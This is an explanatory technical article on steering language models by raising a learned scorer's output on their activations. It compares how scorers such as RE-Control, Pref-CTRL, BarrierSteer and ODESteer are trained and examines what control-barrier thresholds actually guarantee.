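# Steering language models by optimising a learned score: thresholds, cost and scorer error

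## What it means to steer a model by a score

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal calculations as it writes. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. Some steering methods use a second, much smaller model, called a scorer, which takes a snapshot of the internal calculations and returns a single number that estimates how good the resulting text will be. A program then nudges the calculations in the direction that raises this number.

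The two more familiar ways to adapt a trained model are fine-tuning, which changes its weights, and prompting, which changes its input. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) treat steering as a third, which changes the model's activations as it runs. Steering is appealing because a developer can switch it on for one request and off for the next, or adjust its strength, without retraining the model. Ostermann and colleagues caution that steering alone does not guarantee robustness or safety, and they would use it within a larger system of monitoring and checks.

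### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) gives the example "It is a nice day.", which has six tokens, including the full stop. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

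A language model processes text through a series of layers, usually a few dozen, before picking the next token. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list for every token position from the previous layer's lists. An activation is one such list, at one layer and one position. In the models steered in *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a recent method of this kind, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Training leaves structure in these numbers that nobody designed, and researchers have found that properties such as sentiment or truthfulness often correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. The last layer's activation at the newest position determines the probabilities for the next token, so editing an activation shifts those probabilities. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, a small shift early on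 can lead to a very different answer.

The most popular edit is also the simplest, according to Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers. It consists of adding something to the activation. In the notation of Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, this activation addition is

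ã = a + T·v(a)

where a is the original activation, v(a) is the direction of the edit, T is its strength, and ã is the steered activation that the rest of the model then works with. Imagine an activation of only two numbers, a = (1, 2), with v = (2, 1) and T = 0.1. The steered activation is (1.2, 2.1). A real edit is the same sum with a few thousand more terms, and the program usually repeats it for each new token. Wehner and colleagues report that steering at every step works better than steering only at the first, since the effect of a single edit fades as the text goes on. It also does more harm to the quality of the writing.

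### Two ways to find the direction

Adding two vectors is easy, so most of the research is about how to find v. Input reading and output optimisation are the two methods in Wehner and colleagues' taxonomy that matter here.

Input reading starts from examples. A researcher might put the same questions to a model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, and record the activations each time. The quickest way to get a direction from the two sets of activations is to take the difference in means, which is the honest average minus the dishonest average. If the honest activations average (3, 2) and the dishonest ones (1, 1), the direction is (2, 1), the v used above. Another way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to predict which set the activation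 came from. The weights then serve as v. Wehner and colleagues report that the difference in means performed best in six of seven papers that compared ways of calculating the direction.

In output optimisation, the researcher chooses a way to score what the model produces, then searches for a change to the activations that improves the score. BiPO, for instance, gradually adjusts a vector so that adding it to the activations makes the answers people preferred more probable and the answers they rejected less probable. The score applies to the text, and the vector stays fixed after the search.

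Zhao and colleagues kept the category of output optimisation but applied the score to activations rather than finished text. In their account, output optimisation means choosing v to increase a function s(a) that scores the activation itself. Their example is RE-Control, from Kong, Wang and colleagues' *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, which runs its scorer again at each token. Because activations can be scored in the middle of a sentence, the direction of the edit can depend on what the model is doing at that moment.

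Wehner and colleagues conclude that whether input reading or output optimisation works better depends on the concept. Several papers report that output optimisation works better, but those papers were also proposing new output optimisation methods. Wehner and colleagues found only two comparisons that they consider unbiased. One showed that input reading was better at controlling the sentiment of a text, and the other that output optimisation was better at controlling concrete topics. Both comparisons use the older sense of the term, in which the text is what gets scored, so they provide little evidence about scorers that grade activations.

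### Scorers, reward models and gradients

A reward model is a separate model that reads a finished response and gives it a score. It usually learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, and is trained to give the preferred response the higher score. AI companies have mostly used reward models for fine-tuning, where the score guides changes to the language model's weights.

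Steering needs a score before the response is finished, and a partial sentence is harder to judge. Miyaoka and Inoue note that their sentiment classifier can judge "It is a nice day." accurately but may do worse with "It is a". A scorer uses the activation instead of the words, on the assumption that the activation already holds some information about how the sentence will continue. In RE-Control, the scorer is a value function, a network of two or three layers that Kong and colleagues train to predict the reward the finished response will get. Its output therefore estimates a reward model's output, which itself estimates what people would prefer, and errors can enter at either stage.

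Scorers can be simpler than this. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), an early system of the same general design, used classifiers for attributes such as topic and sentiment. Some of these classifiers were a single learned layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model they steered.

That system and RE-Control both use a gradient. The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation, and each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that number increases. Together, the slopes give the direction in which the score rises fastest. Suppose the scorer for the two-number activation multiplies the numbers together, s(a) = a₁ × a₂. At (1, 2) the score is 2. A small increase in the first number raises the score by twice as much, and a small increase in the second raises it by an equal amount, so the gradient is (2, 1). One step along the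 gradient with T = 0.1 leads to (1.2, 2.1), where the score is 2.52.

This first step is the same edit that the difference in means produced earlier, but the next step differs. At (1.2, 2.1) the gradient is (2.1, 1.2), so the direction of the climb changes slightly, whereas the difference in means gives (2, 1) at every activation. A nonlinear scorer can therefore adapt the edit to the activation.

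This calculation uses no text. The score rose from 2 to 2.52 because the step changed the two numbers in a direction that increases their product, and it would have risen by the same amount if that product had nothing to do with good writing.

### A threshold turns the score into a barrier

Increasing an activation's score leaves open how high the score should be. One answer is to pick a threshold, ε, and count an activation as acceptable when its score is at least ε. Zhao and colleagues observed that a score with a threshold has the same form as a barrier function, which control engineers use to keep machines operating safely.

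The lane-keeping system in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) shows how the tool works. The car is safe as long as its sideways offset from the lane centre, y, does not exceed a limit y_m in either direction. Let h = y_m − |y|, the distance left before the car reaches the limit. If the limit is half a metre, a car 30 centimetres off centre has h = 0.2, and a car 60 centimetres off centre has h = −0.1. The positions where h is zero or more make up the safe set. A controller that keeps h from dropping below zero makes this set forward invariant, meaning that a car that starts inside it stays inside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to work by Nagumo in the 1940s and list walking robots and quadrotors among its later uses.

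For a scorer, the barrier function is

h(a) = s(a) − ε

and the safe set is every activation with h(a) ≥ 0. With ε = 2.5, the two-number activation began outside the set, at h = −0.5, and the single step uphill brought it just inside, at h = 0.02.

Barrier functions apply to systems that change over time, and an activation does not obviously do so. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat activation addition as one step along a continuous path, with the strength T as time. The update ã = a + T·v(a) is a single step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for approximating solutions to the differential equation ȧ = v(a). Stronger steering means following the path for longer. Time here refers to progress through the edit of one activation, not from word to word.

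Other researchers defined the time steps differently. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) had already applied barrier functions to language models, treating the growing text as the state and each new token as a time step. Their system blocks any candidate token that would lower the text's score too far, and it doesn't change the activations. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the work of Zhao and colleagues, tracks the model's activations from token to token and uses a learned safety classifier to define the safe set. By October 2026, a survey, *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), described barrier functions as one way to align a model without further training. Zhao and colleagues added the claim that existing steering methods were already defining barrier functions, though not under that name.

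Their claim also covers input reading, and the comparison shows that scores lack a built-in boundary between desired and undesired activations. For the difference in means and for linear probes, the implied h(a) is the logarithm of a ratio: how common an activation is among the desired examples, divided by how common it is among the undesired ones. (For the difference in means, this holds only if both sets have a simple bell-shaped spread.) The boundary is where h(a) is zero, which means the activation is equally common in both sets. On the reward scale that Zhao and colleagues used to measure helpfulness, by contrast, nine in ten of the unsteered answers from Falcon-7B fell below about −5.5, while the best tenth from Qwen2.5-7B scored above 2.9. Zero has no special meaning on that scale or for a scorer trained to predict such rewards, so someone has to choose ε.

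The car comparison also makes activation steering look slightly better than it is, because Xu and colleagues knew where the lane was. Their difficulty was in controlling the car. Their controller also has to track the car's sideways speed, heading and rate of turn, and at highway speeds it may move the front wheels by only two or three degrees. Activations are easy to move, since the edit goes wherever v sends it, but the boundary of the safe set is uncertain because it lies wherever the scorer's output equals ε. "Safe set", a term from control theory, here means the activations that the scorer accepts, whatever text they produce.

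Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can score any quality that can be expressed as a number, without matched examples of good and bad behaviour. But they object that this approach needs the extra computation of a scoring model and depends heavily on that model's accuracy, warning that "inaccurate scoring can lead to ineffective or even harmful steering". They had a reason to press these objections, because their own method, ODESteer, builds its barrier from contrasting examples and needs no separate scorer, but the objections are fair. They leave three questions. When an edit raises h(a) to zero, what does that guarantee, and does the guarantee apply to the text or only to the score? How much computation does the scoring model require, both in training and at every token? And what happens to the answer when the scorer is wrong?

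## Training a scorer on activations

The answers to all three questions depend on how a developer trained the scorer. Each training example pairs an activation with the score that the scorer should return for it. Activations are plentiful, but the scores are harder to get because nobody can tell from an activation how helpful the answer will be. Each of the methods below therefore starts from a judgement of a whole response and derives a target for single activations from it, and each introduces its own errors in doing so.

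### Predicting the final reward

Kong and colleagues published RE-Control in 2024, and researchers still build on it and compare their methods with it. They started from prompts in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 161,000 training examples, each with a prompt and two responses, one of which a person preferred. They had the language model write its own response to each prompt, at most 128 tokens long, and recorded the last-layer activation at every token. They then gave the finished text to a reward model, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on the human preferences in the same dataset.

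This produces one reward for as many as 128 activations. To get targets for the rest, Kong and colleagues used the Bellman equation, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. If s_t is the model's state at token t and V(s_t) is its score, the equation requires

V(s_t) = average of V(s_{t+1}), before the last token

V(s_t) = r, at the last token

where r is the reward. The average covers every token the model might choose next, weighted by its probability. Suppose that half of the possible continuations lead to a reward of 6 and the other half to a reward of 2. The unfinished response then deserves a score of 4.

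Working out that average would mean following every possible continuation. Kong and colleagues instead used the one continuation that the model wrote, and trained the scorer to minimise a squared error:

L = Σ (V(s_t) − v_t)²

The target v_t is V(s_{t+1}), or r at the last token. The sum runs over all tokens of all responses. The training program treats v_t as a fixed number, so it adjusts only the earlier score to match the later one.

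Suppose a four-token response has a reward of 6, and a half-trained scorer returns 1, 2, 1 and 3. The targets are 2, 1, 3 and 6, so the squared errors are 1, 1, 4 and 9, and the loss is 15. The last target is the reward model's score, while each of the others is the scorer's own output for the next token, which is still inaccurate at this stage. As training continues, the last score approaches 6, so the target for the third score does too, and the earlier scores gradually follow, back to the start of the response.

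Training a scorer on its own outputs is called bootstrapping. It turns a mistake near the end of a response into the target for the tokens before it. When the scorer is a neural network, there is no general guarantee that its scores will settle on the right values. Kong and colleagues trained theirs for 100 passes through the data and suggest algorithms with proven convergence as future work.

A second weakness is that Kong and colleagues used only one response per prompt, though the method allows any number. If a model answers a question well nine times in ten, a single sample shows either a good answer or a bad one, but the scorer has to predict the average. It can still approximate that average by pooling similar activations from other prompts, as long as those activations should get similar scores.

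### What the value function leaves out

Textbook optimal control repeatedly estimates how well the current way of acting will turn out, then improves it. Kong and colleagues ran this cycle only once, to keep the steered model close to the original. Their value function, V, therefore estimates the reward a response will get if the unsteered model finishes it.

During steering, however, the program edits the activation at every new token. A score of 4 after an edit means that the response should earn about 4 if no more edits follow. The estimate is too low if later edits improve the text and too high if they damage it. Overestimates can't be detected from the training data because none of it came from a steered model. More rounds of training, with responses sampled under steering, would address this problem. Kong and colleagues mention extra rounds as a possible extension.

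The scorer also receives less information than the theory assumes. These language models are transformers, which store intermediate results called keys and values at every layer for every earlier token and use them to compute each new one. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a proper value function would take all of this as input. Theirs takes only the last-layer activation, which determines the probabilities for the next token but not for the tokens after it. Two half-written answers that are both about to continue with "the" may have nearly the same last-layer activation, and therefore get nearly the same score, even though they end very differently.

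Kong and colleagues found that training the scorer on the last layer's activations worked well enough in practice. Their scorer was a three-layer network for Vicuna-7B and a two-layer network for Falcon-7B. They also suggest training a scorer at each layer and keeping the most accurate one, and they outline a version that adds a summary of the stored keys and values to the scorer's input.

None of these changes would correct the reward model. Suppose it gives long answers an extra point whether or not the length helps. A value function trained on its rewards will learn to predict the extra point, and better training will only make that prediction more accurate. Only a better source of rewards would fix this. For some goals this is easy, because r can come from a simple rule. In Kong and colleagues' example of a concise summary, r is 1 if the summary has fewer than ten words and 0 otherwise.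 That rule judges length without error, but it also gives a 1 to a useless summary of nine words.

### Adding preference pairs

HH-RLHF contains human comparisons, but RE-Control's value function learns about them only second-hand, through the reward model. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps RE-Control's squared error, now averaged over tokens and called the regression loss, and adds two losses that use the comparisons directly. The first is a margin loss:

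L_margin = −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected))

Here V(preferred) and V(rejected) are the scores at the last tokens of the two responses in a pair, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Reward models usually learn from this formula too, so the margin loss partly trains the scorer as a reward model. The scorer therefore learns from human preferences directly as well as through the separate reward model, and mistakes in that model do not affect what the scorer learns directly.

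The margin loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, so a scorer trained on this loss alone has no fixed scale, and a threshold such as 2.5 would be meaningless. The regression loss sets the scale by tying scores to actual rewards. The margin loss also never reaches zero. Even a lead of five points leaves a loss of about 0.007, so training can always lower the loss a little by widening the gap.

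The other addition is a regulariser, a term that restrains a model during training:

L_regulariser = (V(generated) − V(preferred))²

V(generated) is the score at the last token of the language model's own response. If that score is 1 and the preferred response scores 5, the penalty is 16. *Pref-CTRL* adds this penalty to prevent over-optimisation and keep the writing fluent, and reports that the margin loss without it sometimes made the steered answers worse. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three terms.

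The regulariser penalises the gap between the two scores even when the model's own answer really is much worse than the preferred one. In such cases it makes the scores less extreme but also less accurate. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be determined from the formula.

Preference pairs also have problems. The other dataset in *Pref-CTRL*, Stanford SHP, has about 349,000 training examples, each with a Reddit post and two comments. The higher-rated comment counts as preferred, but Reddit users may well upvote a comment because it is funny. The scorer also trains on activations from the language model reading other people's text, whereas steering applies it to activations from the model generating its own. Finally, both new losses use only the last token of a response. Most of the steering happens mid-sentence, where these losses influence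 scores only indirectly, because the same network scores every position.

### Copying one label to every token

A developer who mainly wants to prevent harmful answers may have only responses marked safe or unsafe, without rewards or preferences. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained BarrierSteer's classifiers on such labels. They took 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models, and used nine attack methods to produce prompts that might elicit each behaviour. A separate classifier, built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers set aside another 80 behaviours for testing.

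Each layer-20 activation in a response receives the label of the whole response. A few hundred behaviours yield about 2.75 million labelled activations for each language model. Every training target comes directly from these labels, so there is no bootstrapping.

Many of the copied labels are questionable. If an answer opens with "Of course, here is some background", continues with two paragraphs of harmless chemistry and ends with instructions for making a poison, all of its activations are labelled unsafe, including those from the opening words. Tran and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that an activation reflects the prompt and all the text so far, not just the current word. The same opening words therefore produce different activations after a request for poison than after a request for a cake recipe.

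This is a good defence when the outcome can be predicted from the prompt. It is weaker when the same prompt can lead to different outcomes. If a model sometimes complies with a prompt and sometimes refuses halfway through, almost identical activations will have opposite labels.

The loss function determines what the scorer does with such conflicts. BarrierSteer uses four small networks, b₁ to b₄, and accepts an activation only if all four return zero or more. Writing [x]₊ for x when x is positive and for zero otherwise, the losses are

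L_safe = Σ [−b₁(a)]₊ + [−b₂(a)]₊ + [−b₃(a)]₊ + [−b₄(a)]₊, over safe activations

L_unsafe = Σ [min_k b_k(a) + m]₊, over unsafe activations

L = L_safe + λ·L_unsafe

where min_k b_k(a) is the lowest of the four scores, m is a margin and λ is the weight on unsafe examples. These are called hinge losses, because they are flat on one side and rise steadily on the other.

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the four networks return 0.5, 2, −0.3 and 1. If the activation is safe, the loss is 0.3, all from the one negative score. If it is unsafe, the loss is zero, because −0.3 is below −0.2. So a safe activation has zero loss only when none of the scores is negative, while an unsafe one needs just one score at or below −0.2.

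The choice of λ determines how readily the scorer rejects an ambiguous opening, one whose activations occur in both safe and unsafe responses. Consider a single network and a group of identical activations, a fraction p of which are labelled unsafe. A score of zero gives an average loss of λpm, all from the unsafe examples, and a score of −m gives (1 − p)m, all from the safe ones. No other score gives a loss below the lower of these two, so the network should reject the group when p is greater than 1/(1 + λ). This threshold is a half when λ = 1 and a quarter when λ = 3.

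The same calculation shows that the score is not a probability. Once a safe activation's score reaches zero, raising it further does not reduce the loss, so training provides no basis for treating an activation that scores 5 as safer than one that scores 0.5.

The amount of usable data also varies widely between models. Of the activations that Tran and colleagues collected from Ministral-8B, 54 per cent were unsafe. For Llama-2-7B, on which most of the attacks failed, under 4 per cent were unsafe, or about 100,000 activations. These came from a far smaller number of unsafe responses, because each response supplies many activations that all share one label.

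An earlier method, SaP, also treats a classifier's boundary as a limit on activations. According to Tran and colleagues, SaP learns from the same kind of labels but can learn only flat boundaries, and it uses 30 of them in a learned space of 16,384 features. BarrierSteer's networks can learn curved boundaries, which can follow the labels more closely, but this helps only to the extent that the labels are right.

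Here the labels come from another model, the HarmBench classifier, which creates a problem similar to the one RE-Control has with its reward model. If the classifier overlooks some kind of harm in a response, every activation in that response gets the wrong label. Tran and colleagues also used this classifier to judge the steered responses, so the same harm would not show up in the test results. They say that their guarantees hold only if the learned boundary captures the intended idea of safety, and that the boundary may miss any harmful behaviour absent from the training data.

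### ODESteer's density ratio is also a fitted scorer

ODESteer appears to avoid these troubles, since it has no reward model and no neural network to train. Zhao and colleagues use the same logarithm of a ratio that a linear probe implies, where p₊ and p₋ are how common an activation is among positive and negative examples, such as truthful and false answers:

h(a) = log (p₊(a) / p₋(a)) = w·φ(a) + b

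The list φ(a) contains features computed from the activation, w gives each feature a weight, and b is a constant.

The features make this more than a linear probe. Zhao and colleagues wanted the score to depend on products of pairs of numbers in the activation, because a product can reflect that two numbers are high at the same time. An activation of 4,096 numbers has more than eight million such products, too many to use directly, so they scale each activation to length one and use a technique called polynomial count sketch to compress the products into 8,000 random mixtures. Logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a linear probe, then finds the weights. The constant b includes a correction if the two sets differ in size.

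Logistic regression doesn't use bootstrapped targets, and its training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. It also runs in the scikit-learn software library with few settings to choose.

But h(a) is still a learned function that scores activations, and ODESteer steers by raising that score. If someone swapped the positive and negative labels in the toxicity data, the same procedure would return −h(a) and steer just as steadily towards toxic text. Doing without a reward model removes one source of error, but ODESteer still depends on accurate scoring, so Zhao and colleagues' warning about inaccurate scoring applies to their own method as much as to RE-Control.

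Some of the scorer's errors could come from its training data. For helpfulness, Zhao and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from ratings by an AI model, so the method still relied on a judging model at an earlier stage. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong, expanded into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. They trained on 40 per cent of these, or roughly 2,400 pairs, which is far fewer than the 8,000 features. A classifier with more weights than examples can usually separate its training data perfectly, whether or not the pattern it finds is real. Penalising large weights reduces this problem but does not remove it.

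Zhao and colleagues also collected activations only from the last token of each text, whereas RE-Control and BarrierSteer use every token of a response. They argue that this matches how steering works, because the program always edits the newest token. Training on the last token also avoids the copied labels of BarrierSteer. But the newest token during steering is usually in the middle of an answer, while for UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA the training activations come from the end of one. A scorer trained only on finished answers may be worse at telling true from false after three words, when the answer could still turn out to be either.

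### Choosing a scorer to suit the data

A developer who can score finished text but has no labelled examples should train a value function, because the language model can generate as many responses as the budget allows. The first change to Kong and colleagues' recipe would be to sample several responses per prompt instead of one, which would show directly how much the reward varies for the same prompt. If a short program can check the desired quality, such as the length of a summary, that program should replace the reward model.

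Preference pairs are worth adding when they cover something the reward model judges badly. Without a reward model, pairs alone are enough to train a scorer by logistic regression, but the features should be only as complex as the number of pairs supports. With a few hundred pairs, a linear probe or the difference in means is safer, because a scorer with 8,000 features could easily fit noise. Ten thousand pairs may justify a scorer like ODESteer's.

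Safe and unsafe labels suit a classifier like BarrierSteer's if the model has produced enough responses of both kinds. If the model rarely produces unsafe responses when attacked, collecting more of them will probably help more than using a larger network. If annotators can mark where in a response the harm begins, the developer can leave out the activations before that point, or label them separately, and avoid much of the error from copied labels.

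The training activations should resemble the ones that the program will later edit. They should come from the same layer of the same language model, since the numbers in an activation have no shared meaning across models. Text that the model generated is better than text it was given, and the examples should include unfinished sentences because the scorer will mostly grade those.

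## What a threshold on the score guarantees

Zhao and colleagues state that if steering always raises the barrier function, h = s − ε, an activation outside the safe set "will eventually enter" it and remain there. Under that condition, an activation that follows a continuous path does remain in the set once inside, but one that starts outside may never enter, even if the scorer has no flat spots. Both claims cover only the edit of a single activation, not what happens once the model picks its next token.

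### Two conditions on the path

While an activation follows the path ȧ = v(a), its barrier value changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(a)·v(a)

where ∇h is the gradient of h, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. Zhao and colleagues require this rate to be positive everywhere:

∇h(a)·v(a) > 0 for every a

Control engineers usually ask for something different. In its simplest form, the standard condition given by Ames and colleagues is

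ḣ ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Take α = 1. At h = 0.2, inside the safe set, h may fall at a rate of up to 0.2. At h = 0.1 it may fall at half that rate, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. The activation can drift towards the boundary but cannot cross it.

Inside the safe set, Zhao and colleagues' condition is stricter than the standard one because it forbids any fall in the score. Once an activation reaches any score, such as 3, it can never drop below that score again, so ε is not a special boundary. Ames and colleagues consider conditions of this kind stronger than safety requires. Outside the safe set, the standard condition is stricter. At h = −2, it requires h to rise at a rate of at least 2, whereas Zhao and colleagues' condition allows any rise, however slow.

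Steering along the gradient of the score meets their condition almost automatically. Because ε is a constant, h and s have the same gradient, and with v = ∇s the rate is

ḣ = ∇s·∇s = |∇s|²

This rate is the sum of the squared slopes, so it is positive unless every slope is zero. For the scorer that multiplies two numbers, the gradient at (1, 2) is (2, 1) and the rate is 5. ODESteer first divides the gradient by its length, which lowers the rate to about 2.2 and leaves the direction unchanged.

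The threshold no longer appears in this calculation. Raising ε from 2.5 to 250 moves the boundary of the safe set a long way but leaves the gradient, and therefore the edit, unchanged. The threshold matters only if the program uses it, for example to skip activations that already score high enough or to stop following the gradient when h reaches zero. ODESteer does neither, and follows the gradient for a fixed time T whatever the value of h.

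### A path that rises forever and never arrives

Consider this barrier function of two numbers:

h(x, y) = y⁴ − 2y² − 1 − e^(−x)

Its slope in x is e^(−x), which is positive everywhere, so the gradient is never zero and gradient ascent satisfies the condition of Zhao and colleagues at every point. The safe set is also non-empty, since h = 6 at x = 0, y = 2.

If ascent starts at x = 0, y = 0.5, h is initially about −2.44. The slope in y is 4y³ − 4y, which is −1.5 at this point, so ascent steadily lowers y towards zero. Meanwhile x grows more and more slowly, because the slope in x shrinks as x increases. Every term of h except the −1 tends to zero, so the barrier value keeps rising but never exceeds −1. It is about −1.5 at time 1, −1.1 at time 9 and −1.01 at time 99.

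Every start with y strictly between −1 and 1 leads to this same limit, while a start at y = 1.2 moves in the other direction and soon enters the safe set.

A low local peak in the score is a simpler obstacle. If h has an isolated local peak with a value of −1, the gradient is zero at that one point, but every path that starts nearby ends there. Zhao and colleagues prove that ODESteer's h rises "almost everywhere", which means that the exceptions have zero volume in activation space. Paths from a large region can still end at such a point. ODESteer's barrier must have some of these exceptions. It depends only on an activation's direction, because its features come from activations scaled to length one, and a smooth function of direction has a maximum somewhere, where its gradient is zero. A peak inside the safe set does no harm, but a lower peak outside it would trap activations.

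The claim needs a minimum rate of increase for h. If ḣ is at least some positive constant c whenever h is negative, an activation that starts at h = −0.5 must enter the safe set within time 0.5/c. When steering follows the normalised gradient, as in ODESteer, ḣ equals the gradient's length, so a length of at least c everywhere outside the safe set is sufficient. The counterexample does not meet this condition because the gradient's length falls towards zero.

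The difference in means and linear probes pass this test because their gradient is the same at every activation. Given enough time, steering with either one always reaches the set that the scorer defines as safe. A neural network's slope can flatten out, so steering with a scorer like RE-Control's is not guaranteed to reach its safe set unless someone proves a minimum slope for that scorer.

The standard condition doesn't guarantee entry either. It allows ḣ to equal −αh exactly, in which case the shortfall shrinks but never reaches zero. With α = 1, a shortfall of 1 falls to 0.37 after one unit of time and 0.007 after five. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) proved that paths starting near the safe set approach it. Their proof requires the condition to hold throughout an open region containing the set, and either the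 set must be closed and bounded or the paths must continue for all time.

Control theorists have stronger conditions for systems that start outside. *Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) uses one that, for negative h, reads

ḣ ≥ γ|h|^ρ, with γ > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1

With γ = 1 and ρ = ½, a path that starts at h = −1 enters the set within two units of time. The square root of a small shortfall is much larger than the shortfall, so the path keeps up its speed near the boundary.

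*Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another method, which is to tighten the constraint that the system violates. For steering, this would mean aiming for h = 0.1 instead of h = 0. A path that starts at h = −1 and approaches 0.1 exponentially has to cross zero, and with α = 1 it does so within 2.4 units of time.

In practice, steering stops after a finite time T. ODESteer takes ten steps of length T/10, with T between 3 and 4 for Mistral-7B and between 20 and 23 for Falcon-7B. Because the normalised gradient has length one, an activation can move a distance of at most T, so it will not reach a safe set that is further away.

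Finite steps can even break the claim that an activation inside the safe set stays inside. Let h(x) = 0.1 − x², with the activation at x = 0.1. The activation is inside the safe set, with h = 0.09, and h increases towards x = 0. A step of length 0.5 in that direction overshoots the peak and lands outside the set at x = −0.4, where h = −0.06.

Zhao and colleagues tracked ODESteer's score, h, along the steering paths of 100 randomly chosen activations from false answers in TruthfulQA, and found that it rose consistently. This is good evidence that ten small steps are enough for ODESteer to raise h on that dataset. Other scorers would need the same check, since their peaks and flat regions are in different places.

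### From one token to the next

Forward invariance holds only in steering time, within one edit. Once the program has picked the next token, the model computes a new activation, which does not start where the edited one ended and may already lie outside the safe set.

For a value function, the behaviour in token time follows from the Bellman equation behind RE-Control's training:

V(s_t) = E[V(s_{t+1})]

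where E is the average over possible next tokens. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a scorer with the same equation but use it to choose tokens rather than to edit activations. An exact value function satisfies the equation perfectly until the response ends.

Probability theorists call such a process a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which stays level on average although any single bet can win or lose. Suppose an unfinished response has a value of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. If the next token is equally likely to raise the value to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, the average is still 0.6, but the response falls below the threshold half the time even when the scorer makes no mistake.

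If every good response earns 1 and every bad one earns 0, the value must finish at 0 or 1. A partial response with a value of 0.95 will therefore end at 0 one time in twenty. Forward invariance would require the response to stay above the threshold ε in those cases too, and then 0.95 would be the wrong value. Under random sampling with an accurate value function, a response is certain to stay above ε only when no possible continuation takes it below.

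The objection depends on how the program picks tokens. Zhao and colleagues sampled tokens at random with a temperature of 0.7, which makes the most probable tokens somewhat more probable. Tran and colleagues always took the most probable token in their tests of BarrierSteer, so their responses had no sampling noise.

### How often the value falls to the threshold

Sampling makes certainty impossible, but we can still bound the risk. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an edit has raised the true value to v, and the unsteered model then finishes the response. Let p be the probability that the value ever falls to ε or below.

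Follow each response until its value first falls that far, or until the end if it never does. Because the value stays level on average, the average of 1 − V at the stopping point is still 1 − v. It is at least 1 − ε for the responses that fell and at least 0 for the rest. Therefore

1 − v ≥ p(1 − ε), which gives p ≤ (1 − v)/(1 − ε)

With v = 0.95 and ε = 0.5, the risk is at most 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. A thousand such responses have an expected total of 950 points, 50 below the maximum. Those that fall to 0.5 lose at least half a point each on average, so no more than a hundred can be expected to fall that far.

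This limit depends on how far above the threshold the edit ends. At v = 0.75, the risk may be as high as one half. If the edit stops as soon as it reaches the threshold, v equals ε and the limit is 1, which gives no protection.

The limit is a special case of a theorem that Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, present for machines subject to random disturbances. Their version also covers values that decline on average. If v falls by up to c per token over K tokens, the risk is at most

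1 − (v − ε − cK)/(1 − ε)

An average loss of 0.001 per token over 128 tokens raises the limit from 0.1 to about 0.36. Further edits that gradually damage the text could cause a loss this large.

The calculation also needs a fixed maximum score, which reward models usually lack. Cosner and colleagues prove a second bound that needs no maximum, but it requires limits on the variance of h and on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. For a walking robot, an engineer can estimate both limits from the size of the disturbances. In text, a single "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer, so the limits would have to be large and the bound would be weak.

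### Value functions that do act as barriers

Some value functions satisfy the barrier condition without any allowance for chance, but they don't measure the average final reward. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) proved that if a system earns 1 point for each safe step and stops at the first unsafe one, its value function minus a threshold is a barrier function. The proof assumes that the system has no randomness, that the value function is the one for the best possible controller, and that any unavoidable failure happens within a bounded number of steps.

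These assumptions create a gap between the values of safe and doomed states. If each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, a state that can stay safe forever is worth 100, and a state that must fail within ten steps is worth at most 9.6. No state has a value between the two, so any threshold in the gap separates them. Tan and colleagues show that this still holds when the learned values contain small errors. An average final reward has no such gap. A value of 0.5 could mean that every continuation is mediocre, or that half are excellent and half are terrible.

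Training does not reliably produce a barrier even under these favourable conditions. Tan and colleagues trained value functions on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. Their plainest network scored 493 points and a version with a bounded output scored 500, so both had learned the task by the usual measure. But the barrier conditions held in only 48 per cent of states for the plain network and 75 per cent for the bounded one. A CartPole state has four numbers, while an activation in a typical seven-billion-parameter model has about a thousand times as many.

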